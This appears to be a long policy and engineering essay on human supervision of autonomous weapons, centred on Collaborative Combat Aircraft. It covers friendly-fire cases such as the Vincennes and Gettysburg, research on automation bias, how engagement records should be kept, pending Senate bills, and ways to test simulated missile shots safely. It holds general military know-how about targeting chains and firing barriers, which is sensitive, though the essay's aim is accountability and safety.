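On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system supplied accurate altitude data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

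They had four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and that wasn't enough to stop the wrong shot. In most cases, a CCA operator might have much less time.

People still dispute the reason. The Navy and Congress pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reshape the evidence to fit. Ding cites later reviews that put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The Aegis screen didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work it out "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator". Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

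Another possible cause is a change of track number. In one reconstruction, Aegis merged the airliner's track, number 4474, with a track that another ship had numbered 4131, and kept 4131. The system then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, they were told it was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. A third possible explanation is that the crew misread falling range as falling altitude.

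Ding wants to shift attention from crews to procurement, whereas the official inquiry named human error as the main cause. Both explanations can be true, because a frightened crew will make more mistakes with a display that makes them do the arithmetic themselves. If the track-number story is right, it is a real case of the label swap that could send a CCA's missile after the wrong aircraft.

The Vincennes case also complicates the argument for more human control. Its crew acted against correct information from their computer, whereas Patriot's crews trusted theirs too much when it was wrong. Telling crews to be more sceptical of the software might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have saved the airliner.

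### Friendly fire since 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The jet's crew ejected and survived. A minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, who had attacked the ships that night.

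TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found several of the weaknesses seen in 2003. The friend-or-foe system kept failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know it was down. The data link was unreliable. The ship had restricted its own radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was meant to protect and hadn't helped plan that day's air strikes.

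Other people with better information could in principle have vetoed the shot, but no veto reached the person firing in time. Someone called for a ceasefire, and the crew either ignored the calls or didn't hear them. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

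The investigators still held the captain responsible, calling the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". He had lost situational awareness and his team couldn't help him regain it. Business Insider reported that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. If somebody on board recognised the mistake, human supervision prevented that shot, and it would be useful to know how.

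The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. One fault in how Aegis worked with the friend-or-foe system affected ships across the fleet. Better training might have helped sailors notice that their identification equipment was failing, but it would not have fixed the equipment.

In March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported that Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Of these cases, the F-16 loss is closest to a CCA shot, because one aircraft seems to have attacked another. It can't yet count for or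 against any kind of supervision, because the full investigation was still under way when *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) was published.

The Pentagon announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for attacks on US or allied forces. The new term is narrower than "unintended engagement", which also covers the shooting down of the airliner in 1988.

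### Experiments on consent and automation bias

Accidents can't show how often supervisors succeed, so researchers have run experiments in which they know which of the computer's suggestions are wrong. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) describes an early experiment that compared consent with veto. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They either controlled everything by hand, approved the computer's proposals (consent), or let the computer proceed unless they objected (veto). The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and participants weren't told which kind they had.

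Operators performed clearly better when the system needed their consent than when they could only veto its actions or had manual control. So asking for approval doesn't necessarily reduce performance, and relying on a veto doesn't necessarily free up effort for other tasks. But the study had only 12 participants, the drones of 2002 were far less capable than a CCA, and finding targets is a different task from deciding whether to kill someone. The effects on workload and trust also varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the advice.

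Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, reviewed automation bias in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Cummings argued that time pressure makes it worse, and advised against high levels of automation for military command decisions where conditions keep changing and the software can't be perfectly reliable. If she is right, a supervisor's approval of a shot may not show that the supervisor checked it.

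The largest of these experiments suggests that automation bias varies with people's experience and knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

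This could mean that a short course on AI makes an operator worse at supervising it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft. Fighter pilots, who practise distrusting their displays, might do better, though they might do worse while also flying their own jet.

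A good trial of CCA supervision would have to report how often operators approve wrong targets and how often they reject right ones. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones lets through 10 wrong shots and blocks about 48 good ones. An operator who rejects everything prevents all 50 wrong shots but also blocks all 950 good ones. Either kind of error could go unnoticed if a trial reports only that pilots completed the mission.

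### Pilots directing CCA in a simulator

The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment would be a good place to run such a trial. It is a network of high-fidelity flight simulators in which pilots can use classified sensors and tactics without an adversary watching. The Naval Air Warfare Center announced in January 2026 that F-35 pilots there had controlled several simulated CCA while flying their own simulated jets. FlightGlobal reported that the pilots gave commands on a touchscreen tablet and attacked threats with guided missiles.

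This shows that the interface can handle a complete engagement, at least in simulation. FlightGlobal doesn't report how many CCA each pilot controlled, how heavy the workload was, whether the simulation included any wrong targets, or how many of those pilots refused. Its report is therefore weak evidence that pilots can supervise several armed aircraft well.

The Navy plans to connect simulators for the F/A-18E/F and the EA-18G during 2026 and 2027. It could insert false tracks, swapped labels and dead transponders in these sessions and count how many wrong shots the pilots catch when supervising two, four and eight CCA each. The pilots shouldn't know which sessions contain errors. The gaps between errors should also be long, since a pilot who meets a false track every five minutes will be much more alert than one who hasn't seen any for a month.

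### The school in Minab

The best-known recent case of human approval failing was a strike on a ground target. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

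Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). If a human did make the final decision, their approval didn't prevent the error. AI may not have caused it, since people have bombed the wrong building because of old maps without using AI.

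A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone looked at the school, because many people work on targets at once and some of the planning may have happened weeks earlier. It would be more useful to know who approved the strike, what they saw, how old the information was and whether a warning reached them.

### Does speed make supervision a formality?

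In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI speeds up targeting and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experience with the Patriot missile system partly supports them. The general Hawley worked for when he investigated the 2003 Patriot losses described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In his experience, officials often considered a system to be under "positive human control" if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

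But speed can't be the whole explanation, because the crew of the Vincennes had four minutes. More time helps only if the person can use it to find out something new. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, had even longer when he approved an attack in Afghanistan in 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he recalls that radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. The attack hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

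Ramos wants humans to keep making the lethal decisions in ground combat, though he thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where he considers the sky uncluttered and "sensor discrimination straightforward". The shoot-downs of 2003 and 2024 cast doubt on that. The sky has fewer objects in it than a city street, but friendly jets, enemy missiles and airliners can look alike on a radar display, especially when a transponder fails.

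### Can training, displays or fewer aircraft restore it?

Training affects how people supervise. At a briefing in July 2003, the Army admitted that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). The Army later taught crews to question the computer's labels and added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises.

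In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command team, which was introduced partly because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to run an engagement. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its courses without reaching the expected standard. This shows that completing a course is poor evidence of being able to supervise, but it doesn't prove that training can't work. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script, and that the Army reassigned people before they became expert.

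The case for better displays is stronger, because some of the errors have obvious remedies. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have spared the Vincennes crew from working it out in their heads, and a warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have saved White. Gettysburg's sailors needed a clear indication that the friend-or-foe system had failed. Each of these changes would show the operator information that the machine already has or could easily get. They would help less in a case like the Tornado, where the battery's computer and its crew both lacked the same information.

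Assigning fewer CCA to each pilot shortens the queue of decisions, but it wouldn't have helped with the Tornado either, because the crew was dealing with one threatening track. Two CCA that send a pilot the same false track are not much better than one, and may be worse if the pilot takes their agreement as confirmation.

Some decisions may be better left to automation. Hawley isn't opposed to it, and points out that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving every shot. Distrusting good software can also get people killed. The case for automation is much weaker for a single unidentified aircraft at long range, where the pilot may be able to wait.

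For that aircraft, a supervisor can often help most by asking for more evidence: a controller's check of the flight plan, a reading from a sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults, or 30 more seconds of tracking. The crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have held fire if they had watched a little longer. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited.

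## What must be recorded so that a shot can be reconstructed?

A log of button presses isn't enough to reconstruct a shot. After the 2003 shoot-down near Karbala, an investigator also needed to know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and whether the tactical director's screen showed this. For a CCA's shot, real or simulated, the records have to answer six questions:

- Who authorised what, and did anyone change or withdraw the permission?
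- What did the aircraft sense, including anything that counted against the label "hostile"?
- Which versions of the program, the learned model and the map files were running?
- Why did the target meet each condition for firing?
- What was on the operator's screen, and how old were the data?
- Could anyone still have stopped the shot, and until when?

Aircraft have long carried flight recorders for this purpose. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor and internal status data. The roboticist Alan Winfield says in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* that without one, investigators would find it "more or less impossible to tell what happened". His project has since built and tested several recorders, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots, and drafted an open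 standard (Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022)). Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar proposal that extends to recreational drones.

These proposals are civilian, and small robots are easier to record than a CCA. A CCA's operator may be many kilometres away, so a recorder on the aircraft can't capture what was on the operator's screen. A second recorder has to run at the operator's station, whether that is on the ground or in an F-22.

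### Two simulated shots, entry by entry

The table is an invented record of two simulated engagements. Hardware prevents firing commands from reaching the real missiles throughout. Messages take 0.5 seconds to cross the link in each direction, and the two clocks agree.

| Time | Recorder | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Both | Aircraft runs program 4.2, model 11 and map file 7; station runs map file 8 |
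| 10:02:11.0 | Aircraft | Radar starts track 31, 60 km away at 850 km/h, with no transponder reply |
| 10:02:19.4 | Aircraft | Software labels track 31 "hostile", score 0.93, and proposes it as a target |
| 10:02:19.9 | Station | Screen shows the proposal, with an airline route under the track |
| 10:02:26.3 | Station | Operator refuses, giving the reason "possible airliner" |
| 10:02:26.8 | Aircraft | Gate receives the refusal; track 31 has no permission |
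| 10:09:33.5 | Station | Screen shows track 34, "hostile", score 0.97; a radar aircraft agrees |
| 10:09:40.0 | Station | Operator authorises one shot at track 34 until 10:12:40 |
| 10:11:02.2 | Aircraft | Software requests consent to fire |
| 10:11:02.7 | Station | Screen shows the request, with data 0.5 seconds old |
| 10:11:07.1 | Station | Operator consents |
| 10:11:07.6 | Aircraft | Gate finds the right track, 92.4 seconds left and the target 31 km inside the edge (15 km needed) |
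| 10:11:08.4 | Aircraft | Last moment at which a stop command would work |
| 10:11:08.7 | Aircraft | Simulated missile leaves |

The operator had the second request on screen for 4.4 seconds before consenting. A stop command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, so the operator could have vetoed the shot until 10:11:07.9, 0.8 seconds after consenting. A veto in that time was possible but very unlikely.

The refused shot is more useful for finding faults. The first entry shows that the aircraft and the station had different map files, which may be why the software gave a high score to a track on an airline route. If file 7 lacks the route, engineers have found a dangerous error without anyone firing a missile. A recorder that saved only completed shots would not have kept this evidence.

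### What the Directive and the Senate text require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's technology, and the data it relies on, to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by" the relevant staff. The requirement also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers CCA. "Explainable by" means trained people must be able to explain the technology, which is different from software producing its own explanations.

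The Directive doesn't specify what to record, how long to keep it or who the relevant personnel are. It requires only "appropriate" measures, given the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could do. That should mean a high standard for a jet with missiles, but officials have a lot of discretion.

In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed a more specific rule on records. Section 1647 of its defence bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" sufficient to review an engagement afterwards. The bill is not law, and a July vote to start debating it failed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

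The clause seems to cover CCA even if they are semi-autonomous, because the section extends to AI that helps to validate and engage targets. But it has several gaps:

- The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".
- The bill doesn't define "decision logic", which could mean a list of rules or the inner workings of a learned model.
- The clause doesn't mention software versions or what the operator saw.
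- Its purpose is "post-engagement review", so a programme could argue that it needn't keep records of refused shots.

The clause also exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks. This would cover Patriot in automatic mode, the kind of system whose mistakes in 2003 were so hard to reconstruct.

The wording comes almost unchanged from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. In Kelly's bill, the records must show whether the system let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The committee kept the cross-reference to "subsection (a)", but its own subsection (a) sets a policy of maximising the use of autonomy with appropriate human oversight and within the law. This may be a drafting mistake, but it changes what the reviewers would check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.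 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) confirms that the committee drew heavily on Kelly's bill, though it mostly followed one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

Two other bills are stricter about identifying who was responsible. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require the records to identify the accountable commander, and its records clause has no "practicable" qualification. The U.S. House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* would require procedures to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. Both address the worry that autonomous systems may kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain", as Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026).

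### A log is not an explanation

A trustworthy log can prove what happened and in what order. It can also fully explain a decision that follows fixed rules, and anyone can check the explanation. For example, the gate passed the second shot because the track matched, the permission had 92.4 seconds left, and 31 km is more than 15 km.

Investigators can use the log to prove that the model produced the score of 0.93, but not to explain why, because the model calculated it using perhaps millions of learned values that have no individual meaning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and that such "black-box decisions" may obscure human accountability.

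Engineers can learn more by running the model again. If they have saved its inputs and the exact version, they should get the same score of 0.93, and they can then change one input at a time. If the score falls to 0.40 when they add the airline route, the missing route made a large difference in this case. That is good evidence about one decision, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a different aircraft on a different day.

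A rerun requires the recorder to save everything the model received, which may include a great deal of radar data. Some programs also use random numbers, or give slightly different results depending on which calculation finishes first, so the recorder has to save those numbers and the order in which the calculations finished.

Software can also generate an explanation of its score, such as "fast, no transponder reply, heading for friendly forces". This helps an operator who has only seconds to decide, but it is weaker evidence for an investigator because all three statements can be true of the track even if they did not produce the score. Engineers can test the explanation by rerunning the software with a changed input, such as an added transponder reply, and checking whether the score changes.

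### Clocks, tampering and lost aircraft

A finding that the operator had 0.8 seconds to change their mind is useless if the two clocks used to measure it disagree by a second. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by about 0.07 seconds after an hour. Satellite navigation signals can correct the drift, but an enemy may jam them.

The aircraft and the station can also compare clocks by exchanging messages. The station sends a message at *t*₁ on its own clock and the aircraft receives it at *t*₂ on its clock. The aircraft replies at *t*₃, and the station receives the reply at *t*₄. The aircraft's clock is then ahead by

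((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

If the four times are 0.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.1 seconds, the aircraft's clock is 1.0 second ahead. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction takes 0.2 seconds longer, the estimate is wrong by 0.1 seconds. Recording these exchanges lets an investigator correct the times later and state how uncertain they are. Numbering each message and its receipt also helps establish their order, because a consent can't arrive before someone sends it, whatever the clocks show.

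The Directive requires appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms, though it doesn't mention logs. A common way to detect changes to a log is to use fingerprints, short codes that are computed from data and change if anyone alters it. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone later changes "refuses" to "consents", the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the recorder could still recompute every later fingerprint or delete the last few entries, so the aircraft should regularly send its latest fingerprint to the station. Even then, the method detects only later changes to the log, not false data recorded from a faulty sensor.

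If an enemy shoots down a CCA, the aircraft's half of the record may be lost. The entries in the example would fit in about 6 kilobytes, which would take about 5 seconds to send over a slow link of 10 kilobits per second. The aircraft could therefore send its decisions as it makes them and keep the bulky sensor data on board, encrypted in case the enemy finds the wreck.

Under a stricter rule, the gate would release a missile only after the station acknowledged the record. Jamming could then block the shot, but it can already do that if every shot needs fresh consent. The rule's main drawback would be a delay of about a second.

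### Traceability for legal review

Records also matter before a weapon enters service. The United States reviews new weapons for consistency with the law of war, and the Directive extends these reviews to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* and *Compliance by Design II* (both 2026) that reviewers can judge an autonomous system only if they can predict, explain and trace its behaviour. Older reviews dealt mostly with hardware and with software that stayed the same after the weapon entered service. Mission software can change between flights, so reviewers need logs from simulations, ground tests and flights to see how it behaves in different conditions.

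Mako seems right that logs are necessary, since without them a reviewer has to rely on the supplier's description. But he gives no example of a review that used such logs, and his account of what the companies' systems record is mostly about design. He describes Anduril's and Shield AI's software as "human-on-the-loop", which suggests that a person can veto a shot. He also writes that it only proposes actions and doesn't authorise lethal force by itself, which suggests that a person must approve the shot first. A log of what each person did before each shot would show which description is correct.

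Mako acknowledges that frequent updates make it harder to keep records current. One version number per flight isn't enough, because an aircraft can change programs in the air. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's and Anduril's programs without landing. Two months later, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three programs in a three-hour flight. The recorder therefore has to log every switch, with a fingerprint of each program, model and data file.

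Mako also warns that proprietary algorithms limit how closely the government can examine the software. Under the Air Force's common architecture, a recorder on the aircraft's side could save all the inputs and outputs of a supplier's program without revealing its code. This record would show whether the program requested a shot outside its limits. To find out why it did, engineers need the program itself, so contracts should let the government keep and rerun every version that has flown. Otherwise, investigators would depend on the company whose software may be at fault.

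### Do records prevent anything?

Even a perfect log can't undo the deaths caused by a wrong shot. It may also help officials blame the wrong person, because the entry "operator consents" is much easier to understand than a score of 0.93. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Directive an "inadequate response" to several concerns, including accountability, and better logs wouldn't satisfy critics who think software should never select targets.

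One reply is that accountability changes later behaviour. In HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics and law of autonomous weapons, calls accountability a "feedback mechanism". This is plausible for careless operators and commanders, but accountability does little about a fault that nobody knew existed.

Most of the useful evidence comes from proposed shots that are never taken. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, a record of completed shots contains only the 10 software errors that the operator let through, while a record that includes refusals contains all 50. The fuller record also contains good targets that the operator refused, so someone has to sort the software's mistakes from the operator's. This is easier in a simulation, where testers know what each target is.

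Engineers can also use each refused shot as a test. Before the next version of the software flies, they can give it the saved data for track 31 and check that it no longer proposes an attack. Holding back a version that fails helps prevent a wrong shot.

The Senate committee's text would apply this idea across the Department of Defense through a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, modelled as far as practicable on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The exemption for weapons that intercept sudden attacks doesn't apply to the repository, so Patriot's near misses would probably belong in it. The House committee's version has its own AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme,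 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

It's unclear whether a wrong selection in a simulated shot would count as an incident. It should, because simulated shots are the cheapest source of such cases. Kelly's bill also called for classified briefings to Congress twice a year on lessons from the repository. The committee's text calls for only an annual report on the whole section, so Congress might learn less about particular faults.

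A repository also depends on people noticing mistakes and admitting them. The committee's text would let operators report concerns about reliability or confusing displays without fear of reprisal, which should help. But an operator who wrongly approves a simulated shot at an airliner may never realise it, and so never report it. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of approved shots as well as those reported.

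## Can a simulated shot follow the real decision path safely?

Simulated shots can expose wrong choices of target cheaply, but only if the software and the operator follow the same steps as in a real attack. The more closely they follow those steps, the less there is to stop a practice shot from becoming a real launch. Between 1961 and 1992, real missiles launched during practice attacks hit three friendly aircraft and a Turkish warship, killing eight people. In 2018, a fighter on an exercise over Estonia accidentally launched a missile.

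### Six kinds of test

A test programme can proceed in six steps. At each step, testers replace a stand-in with the real thing, so each shot costs more and they can afford fewer. The "real" column lists only what each step adds.

| Test | Real | Stand-ins | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All-computer run | Mission autonomy software | Everything else, often including the operator | Wrong choices of target, gaps in the release logic | Late messages on the real computers, errors in the simulation itself |
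| 2. Real software on ground hardware | The aircraft's computers, the gate, the operator's station | Flight, sensor data, radio link, missile, target | Overloaded computers, commands in the wrong order, a gate that fails to block | Effects of vibration, cold and a weak radio signal |
| 3. Real aircraft, simulated missile and target | Flight, the radio link, an operator with other things to do | Missile, target | Link delays, approaches the aircraft can't fly, slow human decisions | What the radar makes of a real target, faults in the connection to the missile |
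| 4. Inert missile carried | The missile's weight, drag and connector | Rocket motor, warhead, usually the target | Excess loads, loose connections, stray signals if the missile records them | Whether the missile ignites and leaves cleanly |
| 5. Missile launched at a digital target | Rocket motor, the full release sequence | Target, often the warhead | Failed ignition, unsafe separation, bad target data sent to the missile | Whether the aircraft would have found and identified a real target, or the missile homed on it |
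| 6. Missile launched at a target drone | A solid object to detect, track and hit | The enemy, often the warhead | Errors anywhere between detection and impact | Faults too rare for a few shots, and the effects of jamming or mixed traffic unless testers add them |

A test with a digital target leaves out more than the table suggests. The simulation supplies the target's position and often its identity, so any error in the label "hostile" is one the testers chose. The mistakes that killed people in 1988 and 2003 were unplanned and came from real equipment and real traffic.

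The third step doesn't need an expensive aircraft. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a December flight off California in which Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A jets, which the US Navy normally uses as targets. A virtual F/A-18 led the mission and told the jets to defend patrol areas, and they responded to two simulated enemy aircraft. The flight is evidence that software can take tasks and manoeuvre in an exercise that mixes real and simulated aircraft. NAVAIR doesn't mention a simulated shot, so the flight isn't evidence that anyone has tested release logic in such an exercise.

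The Air Force's captive-carry flights belong on the fourth step. General Ken Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, said that this testing would also validate "safe separation", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. A missile that stays on its rail can help with that only indirectly, by measuring the airflow and vibration that engineers need to predict how a missile will separate. Engineers still need an actual release to check those predictions.

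Testers learn most if they repeat the same engagement at several steps of testing. Suppose the software requests a shot 92 seconds into an engagement on the ground and 97 seconds into the same engagement in the air. The five-second difference has to come from something that was simulated on the ground but is real in the air, such as the wind or the radio link. If testers change the target, the software and the aircraft at once, they can't tell which one caused a difference.

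When a missile launch exposes a fault, engineers should also go back and try to reproduce it in an all-computer run. If they can't, the simulation is missing something, and the thousands of simulated runs that passed were weaker evidence than they seemed.

### What has to stay the same

A simulated shot mirrors a live decision if only the final effect differs, meaning that no missile leaves. Everything before that has to match.

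The simulated shot has to run on the exact software file that will fly with real weapons. Developers often want a test version that saves more data or skips a slow start-up check. Such a version can run at a different speed, which could hide some faults that appear only when two messages arrive within a few thousandths of a second of each other. The fingerprints that protect a log can also confirm that two aircraft are running identical files.

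The authorisation checks also have to be the same as for a real shot. A script that immediately approves every request is fine for studying tactics in a fast simulation. But because its approvals never arrive late, it can't expose a fault in which the aircraft stores a late consent and applies it to the wrong authorisation. In at least some runs, a person has to set the limits, select the target and give consent through the real controls.

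That person also needs the normal screen, with the same symbols and clutter, and data of the same age. A tidy test display would have hidden the Aegis problem that made the Vincennes crew work out by hand whether an aircraft was climbing.

Messages and delays are the easiest part to get wrong, because a simulated missile has no battery to start. In the earlier case, consent arrives half a second before the permission expires, but a real missile needs a full second to start. If the simulated missile reports that it is ready after a tenth of a second, the practice shot finishes with 0.4 seconds to spare, and testers don't learn that a real missile would miss the deadline. Even ten thousand varied simulated shots would not reveal this fault, because the simulated missile is too fast in all of them.

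After a simulated launch, the software has to count one missile fewer, or it will plan shots with a missile that a real launch would have used. The true count has to be restored before anyone arms the aircraft.

### Where to put the switch

In a real shot, the mission software requests the shot, the gate compares the request with the authorisation, a weapons computer sends the commands, and hardware lets the power and the release consent signal through to the missile. Designers can put the switch between "simulate" and "live" at any point in this chain.

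If the switch is at the start of the decision path, the mission software sends its request to a simulated missile instead of the gate. This keeps practice shots far from the firing circuits, but they don't test anything after the switch. A gate that wrongly blocks good shots or passes bad ones may therefore go unnoticed until the first real attack.

With the switch at the last barrier, nearly everything runs as it would in combat. The gate opens, the weapons computer sends a real firing command, and only one open circuit keeps the missile on its rail. This tests the chain very well, but it is a poor choice when the aircraft carries a live missile, because every practice shot would launch it if that one barrier failed.

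Suppose the barrier lets a command through once in 100,000 times. That sounds safe, but over 10,000 practice shots the chance of at least one real launch is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

If a second, unrelated barrier stays closed during practice and fails once in 1,000 times, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. But practice then doesn't test the chain beyond the second barrier.

One partial solution is to test the chain in two overlapping halves. In flight, the switch sits just after the gate, so the test covers everything up to and including the gate. On the ground, with no missile attached, engineers test everything from the gate to the missile's connector. Together the tests cover every link, but they don't show how the links after the gate behave in the cold and vibration of flight.

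A simulated shot can safely follow the real decision path if the aircraft carries no live weapon. The firing command can travel all the way to a training missile that has a real connector and seeker but no rocket motor. Even if every barrier fails, no missile will launch, and a recorder in the training missile can log that a firing signal arrived. A few live launches over an empty range can then test the remaining parts, which are inside a real missile or operate only as it leaves the aircraft.

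The drawbacks of training missiles are mostly practical. An aircraft carrying them can't defend anybody, and changing the load takes a ground crew's time. An air force that keeps some aircraft armed for emergencies will be tempted to let them join an exercise on the way home. Ground crews can also load the wrong missile, or a pilot can forget which kind is on board.

A hardware cut-off like the one in the illustrative state table is therefore still worth having as a backup in case a live missile goes unnoticed, but it should not be used to justify knowingly carrying one during practice. The aircraft could also read each missile's type electronically and block practice from starting if any has a motor.

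### An electrical fault

On 7 April 1961, two F-100A fighters of the New Mexico Air National Guard made practice attacks on a B-52 bomber. *Sidewinder vs. B-52* (Hollway, 2013) recounts that each fighter carried two live heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles with their safeties on, and that ground control confirmed this with both pilots. One pilot, Lieutenant James van Scyoc, was his squadron's safety officer and had written its operating procedures for the missile. He made five passes without trouble, but on the sixth a Sidewinder left its rail and blew off the bomber's left wing, and three of the eight men on board died.

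The best contemporary source is the Press's *Missile Mishap with Bomber* (1961), a news-agency report in a New Zealand newspaper. Firing a missile normally took four separate steps in sequence, and the board of inquiry found every missile switch properly off. A short circuit had sent the firing signal. According to a 1998 book on the B-52, quoted in C&E Museum's *Casualties of the Cold War*, moisture had seeped into a cracked plug in the firing circuit. Hollway writes that investigators then found the same faulty wiring on almost all the Guard's F-100s. The manufacturer hadn't designed the F-100A to fire Sidewinders, and the launchers were added later.

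The four steps gave no protection against current that entered the circuit by another route, and a perfect software gate would have failed in the same way. A barrier has to sit between the fault and the rocket motor, so only a physical break at the missile itself, or a missile without a motor, would have saved the B-52.

The five uneventful passes gave no hint of the fault, because nobody could see that the firing circuit was close to failing. With a training missile that recorded stray signals, the fault might have produced an unexplained log entry instead of an accident.

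Commanders first banned practice intercepts of Strategic Air Command's aircraft, then allowed them again from about 1 June 1961 with unarmed interceptors only, according to records from a Canadian radar station reproduced by the C&E Museum. Later training used dummy missiles with live seekers but no motors.

### Missing physical barriers

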